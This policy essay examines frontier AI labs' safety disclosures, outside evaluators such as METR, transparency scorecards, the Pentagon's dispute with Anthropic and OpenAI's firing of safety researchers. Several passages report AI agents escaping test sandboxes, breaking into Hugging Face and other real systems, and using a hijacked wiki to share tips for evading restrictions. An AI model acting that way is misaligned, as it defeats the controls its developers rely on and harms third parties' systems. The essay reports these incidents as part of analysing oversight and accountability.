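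METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, pose inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part voluntarily. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, but it was apparently willing to accept scrutiny as long as no regulator could use the results to fine it.

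### Anthropic moves from documents to inspectors

In July 2025, when neither the federal government nor the states had a disclosure law for frontier models, Anthropic proposed one. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and a system card (a summary of the tests on a new model and their results), and that lying about compliance with the framework be illegal. It suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital. It did not include audits or incident reports. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would do harm because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

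In September 2025, three weeks before California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic endorsed it. The company acknowledged that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did much of what the bill required, but argued that a law would stop labs from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. This argument resembles the bonding theory of cross-listing, in which companies list on a foreign exchange to commit themselves to its stricter rules, because a lab that publishes voluntarily can stop as soon as the news is bad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

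Over the following year Amodei came to think that publication was not enough. In June 2026 he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. That September he called for labs to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to build its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers during a test in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

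His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

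Anthropic committed to the first step, allowing outside scrutiny, immediately and regardless of what its rivals did, and it asked governments to require the same of everyone else. It did not promise to slow down by itself. Amodei made the second step depend on the whole industry and on government help, since some forms of cooperation between competitors could be illegal. The third step needs other countries to take part.

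A lab that slowed down alone would give rivals the lead, but it would lose far less by letting inspectors in. Calvin's complaints suggest that Anthropic has moved in opposite directions on slowing down and on letting inspectors in. He objects that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned an earlier unilateral commitment to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei also defends this change on grounds of flexibility. Disclosure may be the easiest commitment for a lab to make alone, and it can also take the place of harder ones.

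Anthropic began to carry out the first step within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also work as evaluators.

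Anthropic has voluntarily given a nonprofit roughly the access that the Commission can compel. But Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and the only penalty would be damage to its reputation.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them over time. The law would require far more than Anthropic's 2025 plan, which relied on labs' own publications.

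### OpenAI asks for more of a law it resisted

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI wanted the European duties to replace California's, whereas a lab that adopted strict rules worldwide would follow both.

A year later, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. In late July 2026, two models that it was testing escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), no disclosure rule applied. California's definition of a critical safety incident didn't cover the break-in, probably because it happened during a test and injured nobody. OpenAI disclosed the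 break-in anyway, and California has since sued the company over it.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. This looks a little like the unraveling that economists predict, since silence became more suspicious once one lab had disclosed an escape. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that researchers later found an earlier episode that OpenAI had not disclosed. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for evading restrictions.

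On 21 August OpenAI published its request to California, becoming the first major lab to call for changes to SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would presumably count. The wiki episode might not, because editing a public wiki doesn't necessarily expose anything confidential.

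### Costly signal or burden on rivals

Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it keeps making large sacrifices for its principles. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he lists the company's support for SB 53 when regulation was politically dangerous, its strong safeguards against biological misuse, its delay of a powerful model called Mythos, its clash with the Department of War and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Most of these are evidence that the company cares about safety, but only its support for SB 53 and its long public reports concern disclosure.

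Sceptics think a leading company is writing rules that suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition pushes labs to take risks, but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing down, and was preparing to go public. The essay appeared days after a departing Anthropic researcher publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Calvin adds that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated would override significant parts of state law.

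A lab's move can signal trustworthiness whatever its motive, as long as it burdens a careless lab more than a careful one. The moves differ a lot by that test. The 2025 proposal put little burden on Anthropic, which already published most of what the law would require. For the same reason, it would not have burdened Google or OpenAI much, so the theory that it was meant to hurt them is also weak. OpenAI's request is less convincing as a signal because it came after the damage and would have bound its rivals to the same duty.

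The embedded evaluators are the most convincing signal of trustworthiness. Anthropic accepted six outsiders with staff access and a right to publish before any rival had to, and such evaluators could seriously harm a lab with something to hide.

### What the scorecards found

In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as safety testing, public reporting and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, the next eight averaged 44%, and Apple, which joined last, scored 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores covered only public disclosures,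 so some of these companies may protect their weights well without saying so.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about how they build their models and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The indicators and the list of companies changed between the two editions, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and with what effects.

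The table sets these scores beside the companies' decisions on the EU Code.

| Company | EU Code | Transparency score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Signed | 95 |
| Writer | Signed | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Not signed | 66 |
| Anthropic | Signed | 46 |
| Google | Signed | 41 |
| Amazon | Signed | 39 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | 32 |
| Meta | Not signed | 31 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | 26 |
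| Mistral | Signed | 18 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 14 |
| Midjourney | Not signed | 14 |

The seven full signatories averaged 49, and the five companies that signed nothing averaged 34. Without IBM, the signatories' average drops to 42. Mistral signed everything and scored lower than Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which signed nothing. The scores are a slightly unfair test of the Code, because much of the information it requires goes to the AI Office instead of the public. But a customer who took a signature as a sign of openness would often have been wrong. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big labs avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to lead.

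*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a level of capability at which the company would pause development. California now makes these frameworks binding, so the law often enforces promises that are not very demanding.

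### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's unscored reviews of Anthropic go deeper than the scorecards because the reviewers saw documents the public cannot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

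The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose. Without the outside review, readers of the published report would have trusted the company a little too much.

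In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

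Outside scrutiny also improved Anthropic's disclosures. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

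The limits of the arrangement appeared in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, which seems broader than the narrow categories it had announced in October. It made the redactions because the material could help other AI developers. This is the cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's model, and it applied to the information that outsiders most wanted. METR could at least say that the redactions existed and which findings depended on them.

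### Serious adoption and labels

Daske and colleagues judged whether companies had seriously adopted accounting standards by whether they changed their reporting more broadly. By that test, Anthropic comes closest to serious adoption, though it made the changes through its own arrangements and kept its legally binding document modest. OpenAI is harder to place because it voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face break-in but kept quiet about the wiki. Mistral's signature looks most like adoption in name only, at least to anyone outside the AI Office.

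The industry's joint pledges of autumn 2026 also look more like labels so far. In late September, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves".

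The accord's four commitments had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. That would put auditors in place a year before Illinois requires them, but Illinois also requires the auditor to report every year and the lab to publish a summary. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, and none of its dated commitments requires a company to publish the findings.

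## Whether customers and governments reward disclosure

Anthropic has let outsiders see more of its work than its rivals have, but this brings in business only if it changes what buyers do. What a lab discloses might lead a buyer to choose it over another lab, pay it more or spend less time checking it. Business that a lab wins through its general reputation for safety isn't evidence that buyers reward disclosure.

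### Business customers

Before a company uses a model in its products or offices, it usually puts the supplier through a security review. Reviewers ask where the company's data will go, who can read it, whether the supplier will train on it and how soon the supplier would report a breach. Many also ask for certificates. To certify an organization under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, an outside auditor checks that the organization has policies, clear responsibilities and a process for assessing AI risks, and that it follows them. The auditor does not test whether a particular model is dangerous. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all hold the certificate for at least some of their services, so it may help a buyer rule out a small supplier but not choose between the large ones.

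Customers also need documents for their own legal duties. A bank that uses a model to assess loans may have to explain to its regulator how the system works and where it fails. The AI Act helps with this by requiring labs to give documentation to companies that build on their models. Paying customers are more likely to use this documentation than any other disclosure the strictest regimes require, and a lab that adopted the rules worldwide would also give it to customers outside Europe, who have no right to it. Model Reports and incident reports go to officials, so customers rarely see them.

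Suppose a bank pays a lab $1 million a year and spends $100,000 a year checking it. If the lab's documents halve that work, the bank saves $50,000, so it would pay that lab up to 5% more than an equally good rival that doesn't provide them. The lab writes the documents only once, and with 1,000 such customers they could be worth up to $50 million a year. But if a rival offers the same documents, neither lab can charge extra for them, and customers keep the savings. A lab that already writes the documents for Europe therefore gains from sharing them elsewhere only until its competitors do the same.

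If business customers worry about their AI suppliers, some of that worry should appear in their reports to investors. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports described how the harm would come about and named specific controls, systems or targets. Risks from AI suppliers and other third parties appeared in 12.2% of reports, up from 0.3%. This figure is rough, because the model's labels for the kind of risk often differed from a human reader's, but the rise is too steep for labeling errors alone to explain.

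Customers who worry more about their suppliers should have more use for those suppliers' documents. But a company can write one general sentence about supplier risk without a Model Report. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may stay vague because specific statements could expose them to lawsuits or alarm investors. If so, some customers may prefer not to receive detailed safety documents, because knowing about a particular danger in a supplier's model would make it harder to excuse themselves later.

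Disclosure was much rarer where the rules were lighter. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from companies on London's Main Market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% from AIM, the lightly regulated market that attracted small companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. AIM companies are smaller, which probably explains part of the gap. Demand for suppliers' documents may grow as the rules for customers tighten. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards should declare under the UK's corporate governance code whether their most important internal controls worked. A board that relies on an AI supplier has a reason to ask for evidence before it makes that declaration.

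The risks that companies discuss in public are mostly not those that frontier disclosure rules cover. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgment of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, and the researchers estimate that the figure for the 1,000 largest is 62%. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgments:

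- discrimination
- weapons and cyberattacks
- fraud and scams
- loss of privacy
- the devaluation of human creativity

Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to deceive people or copy itself. Only weapons and cyberattacks clearly overlap with the catastrophic risks that the three state laws define. Companies may privately ask suppliers about other dangers, but customers who want to know about bias and privacy would learn little from a framework about catastrophes.

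The developers in the sample also focused on the risks that customers talk about. Among companies that make general-purpose models, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample included only publicly traded companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which often write about misalignment.

Market data give no sign that customers pay for transparency. Jaworski and Sutton counted the AI suppliers named in the 2025 annual reports and found Microsoft in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. Google, Amazon and OpenAI rank in the same order in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but three companies would do so by chance one time in six. IBM, which had by far the highest transparency score, and Anthropic, which scored above all three, are not among the four. Microsoft,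 Google and Amazon were already selling cloud computing to companies, which probably matters more than transparency. The count is also a poor measure of market share, because most reports that mention AI don't name a supplier, and a company that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon's cloud may name only Amazon.

In its prospectus, Anthropic says its "safety-focused positioning" attracted some of its customers, but this is a seller's own account, and it concerns reputation, not disclosure rules.

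### Consumers

Disclosure would win a lab customers only if people choosing a chatbot heard about it, understood it and cared about it more than price, convenience or answer quality. They would also have to care about protecting other people. Few people will read a 186-page risk report, so most would depend on journalists or rating groups to tell them which labs are open.

Americans are wary of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views in all five. In the one by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Navigator Research's early October poll, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), found a nearly even split, with 46% viewing AI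 favorably and 45% unfavorably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

People trust AI companies even less than the technology, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026). Johnson's *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026) reports that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests. This distrust should make a voluntary standard easier to start, but only if the public can tell the companies apart. These polls don't show whether it can, because they measure trust in the industry as a whole.

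Some people also use AI products despite distrusting them. According to Navigator Research, more Americans use AI every week than view it favorably, so some weekly users must have a neutral or unfavorable view of it. A lab that earned people's trust therefore might not gain much extra use.

The clearest case of a safety stance attracting users came at the end of February 2026, when Anthropic publicly refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Within days, Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's American store, ahead of OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI had just agreed to supply the military, and some ChatGPT users announced they were switching in protest. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising earlier that month had already pushed Claude up the rankings. Rankings count recent downloads, so they don't show how many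 of the new users stayed or paid.

Those users were reacting to a refusal that was in the news for days. Disclosure rarely gets that much coverage unless a lab reveals something bad about itself, which could drive users away. The case shows that some consumers will change products over a company's principles, but not that they would switch because a company adopted the EU Code.

### What public buyers ask for

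Governments have the staff to study a supplier's documents and can refuse to buy without them. Anthropic had passed several U.S. government reviews before its dispute with the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A defense agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, the Department of War and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, approved Claude at the highest FedRAMP level for unclassified information. FedRAMP is the federal security program for cloud services. These reviews cover security, and a transparency report that meets California's law would not replace them.

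Federal rules specific to language models require little disclosure. An executive order from July 2025 directed agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can show neutrality by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or evaluations, and the order discourages agencies from demanding weights or other sensitive technical data. That December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain a usage policy, a document describing the model, help for users and a way to report problems. The large labs already publish most of this, so they would not need to accept stricter disclosure rules to qualify.

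Signing the EU Code probably helps little in European tenders. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, the criteria for awarding a contract must relate to what the authority is buying, not to bidders' general corporate policies. An authority can ask how a model was tested, and a signatory may find its bid cheaper to prepare because it has already written a Model Report. But the authority can't give a bidder extra points simply for signing, and a non-signatory such as Meta can still bid and offer equivalent evidence. The Commission also publishes model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, but their use is voluntary.

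### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, punished Anthropic over its safety position. The department had used Claude under a policy that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means. The department approved Anthropic's security while the limits were in place, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

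That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

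Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic is the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She canceled the designation under the first law, along with Hegseth's order to contractors. The government's appeal was still pending in October.

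In the second case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). The law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the danger that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive and that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains restrictions into it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the word covered only deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

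On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run, but contractors may do other business with Anthropic.

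The department's supporters argue that the military needs to know its tools will work. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) said in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A buyer with this concern wants fewer limits, so better reports on the limits would not satisfy it.

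The department did raise one concern that disclosure might address. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. A buyer who can't see how a model works could reasonably value a right to inspect it. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. The department was ready to replace Claude with models that are just as opaque, so it was not choosing suppliers by their transparency. The majority was also worried about future versions of Claude, since Anthropic retrains the model each time. A report on the current model could not settle that concern, though permanent access for inspectors might.

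The two courts disagree about whether the department penalized Anthropic for speaking publicly. Judge Lin pointed to an internal memo that justified designating the company a supply-chain risk partly by its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that nobody in the department had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. If Judge Lin is right, labs have some reason to fear that openness will anger a government customer. But Anthropic had publicized its side of a negotiation, so the case offers little evidence of how a buyer would react to a lab publishing test results or reporting an incident.

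The punishment led more than a hundred business customers who had no part in the dispute to contact Anthropic with fears or doubts about working with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood in full. That forecast came from a company seeking a court order, and Judge Lin blocked the measures a month after they began. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, whatever the courts decide. Anthropic also said customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

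The case is strong evidence that a large buyer can punish a company for its position on safety, and that the company can lose other sales as a result. Anthropic could have published every document that the EU, California, New York and Illinois require and still had the same dispute, so the case is weak evidence about how buyers respond to disclosure.

### Better reputation or better product

Anthropic's commercial success does not show that customers pay for safety, because it may also have had the better product. The Pentagon dispute offers some evidence that it did. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over restrictions, government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. Even after the ban, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work. The government wanted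 Claude for its capabilities, and Anthropic's safety position made the sale harder.

IBM is the most transparent company in the index, but its models are not usually ranked among the most capable, and it is not among the suppliers that British companies name most often. One company can't settle the matter, but IBM's example suggests that transparency does not make up for a less popular product.

Some events separate the effect of reputation from that of quality because the model stayed the same while something else changed. Claude was no better on 1 March 2026 than on 25 February, so a change in the product can't explain the rush of consumer downloads or the alarm among business customers. But the consumers were reacting to a public stand and the businesses to a government ban, not to new disclosures. The table rates the evidence for each advantage a lab might expect, after accounting for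 product quality.

| Claimed advantage | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Documents save business customers time and legal work | Customers need such documents, but nobody has measured the savings | Plausible but untested |
| Business customers pay more for a transparent lab | The most transparent companies are not the most widely named suppliers | None found |
| A safety reputation attracts business customers | Anthropic's own statement to investors | Weak |
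| A safety stance attracts consumers | Claude's rise in the app rankings in February 2026 | Moderate for a brief effect |
| Strict disclosure attracts consumers | Polls show distrust of the industry, but not a preference for open labs | None found |
| Disclosure helps a lab qualify for US federal contracts | Agencies ask for documents that large labs mostly publish already | Good for basic documents, none for stricter ones |
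| Signing the EU Code helps in European tenders | It may save effort, but procurement law prevents a bonus for signing | Weak |

A better test would look at a lab that changes its disclosures while its models stay the same. Anthropic did something like this in October 2026, when it gave METR's evaluators permanent access. A researcher with sales data could compare Anthropic's contract renewals and prices over the following weeks with those of a rival that had changed nothing. The comparison could cover only a short period because labs release new models often, and customers might not hear about the change in time.

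The audit summaries that Illinois will require from 2028 would offer a second test, since some will be worse than others. If customers care, a lab with a bad audit should lose business to one with a clean audit soon after publication, even if neither has released a new model. That would show that customers respond to audit results, but testing whether they also reward a lab for volunteering would require a lab that publishes an audit before the law requires one.

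## Whether researchers and investors reward disclosure

Researchers could reward an open lab by joining it, staying there or accepting less pay, and investors could pay more for its shares. But a lab's own researchers already see much of what a disclosure law would reveal, and once the lab sells shares to the public, much older and tougher securities laws require it to disclose information to investors.

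### Where researchers choose to work

There is little public data comparing how well the labs keep their staff. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated from a large database of career profiles what share of each company's recruits were still there after two years. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

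These four companies rank in the same order on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index as they do on retention, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the people SignalFire counted decided whether to stay earlier, and in the 2024 index Meta, which kept the fewest people, scored 60, the highest of the four. Anthropic was also growing quickly and its shares were gaining value, so its staff had good financial reasons to stay.

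Pay offers in 2025 were large enough to hide any preference researchers had for openness. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If a researcher earning $1 million a year would give up a tenth of it to work at a more open lab, that would be a strong preference, but the lost pay would take a thousand years to equal one of those bonuses. There seem to be no public figures showing whether the more open labs pay less, and no survey of how much lab staff value openness.

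The remaining evidence is what people said when they left AI labs, mostly about OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for highly capable AI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. He complained of increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish (Fortune, 2024) and thought that people often dismiss the industry's warnings about AI as hype. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work on the dangers of such systems, which he blamed on the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. The economist Tom Cunningham told colleagues when he left in 2025 that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least two researchers had recently left over such concerns, according to Windows Central, citing a WIRED report. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's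 chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in an internal memo.

These researchers are a handful of people from a company that employs thousands, and those who leave quietly for better pay rarely explain why in public. The ones who spoke out wanted freedom to publish their own research, which disclosure laws do not give them. A lab could send regulators every document the EU and Illinois require and still block an awkward paper by one of its economists. Secrecy drives some researchers away, but nothing suggests that stricter disclosure rules would have kept these researchers from leaving.

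### What staff gain from disclosure

A researcher who ran a test learns nothing from a published summary of it. Staff may learn something from summaries of other teams' projects, and job applicants learn more, though many applicants can ask a friend who works at the lab.

Staff matter more as people who can check what the lab publishes, even if the disclosures tell them nothing new. Suppose 1,000 employees know that a published claim is false, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 63%. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting, it falls to 39%. A careless lab is therefore more likely to face consequences for lying when its employees feel safe, which makes every lab's disclosures more believable to outsiders.

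AI labs have not always made it safe for employees to speak out. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. After the practice became public, whistleblowers complained to the SEC, according to The Information. Anthropic never made equity depend on such an agreement, but by default its severance agreements included similar bans on criticism, which it began removing in June 2024.

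That same month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the labs to accept open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. About half of the signatories stayed anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), which suggests they did not feel safe signing by name. Anthropic and OpenAI have since updated their policies for handling whistleblowers' complaints. The Information also reports that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which contains some.

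### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI defended the firings the next day, calling the researchers' conduct a breach of trust.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked on OpenAI's commitment to keep its models easy to monitor, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in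 dispute over AI risks*). Wang said OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and later fired her for using it. By her account, she had already asked the IT department to remove the access, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and denied that the company had fired them for raising concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the researchers mishandled, and that there was no sign of an outside review of either account. All three had posted in September about safety or the need to slow down. The timing makes retaliation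 plausible but proves little on its own.

Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, but the effect on the remaining staff may be much the same. If Korbak's is accurate, a researcher can lose their job for dealing with an outside evaluator. If OpenAI's is accurate, his former colleagues may still not know what he did wrong. Either way, the cautious choice is to tell evaluators less, which weakens outside evaluation because inspectors rely on employees to explain what documents mean and which ones are missing. The Illinois auditors will have the same problem. A lab could reduce the fear by writing down in advance what staff may share with evaluators, much as Anthropic did with the categories of information it can remove from METR's work.

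The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and OpenAI agreed with that recommendation. Under its plan, OpenAI could therefore bring in more auditors at a time when staff have more reason to be careful around them.

### The limits of whistleblower protection

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had done research for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. A headline at the news site Axios called him the "Anthropic whistleblower", though he was not a whistleblower in the usual sense. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

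Coxon revealed no hidden wrongdoing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. There is no sign that he reported the company to an authority. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that he was due to testify before the city council on 5 October, after its speaker urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

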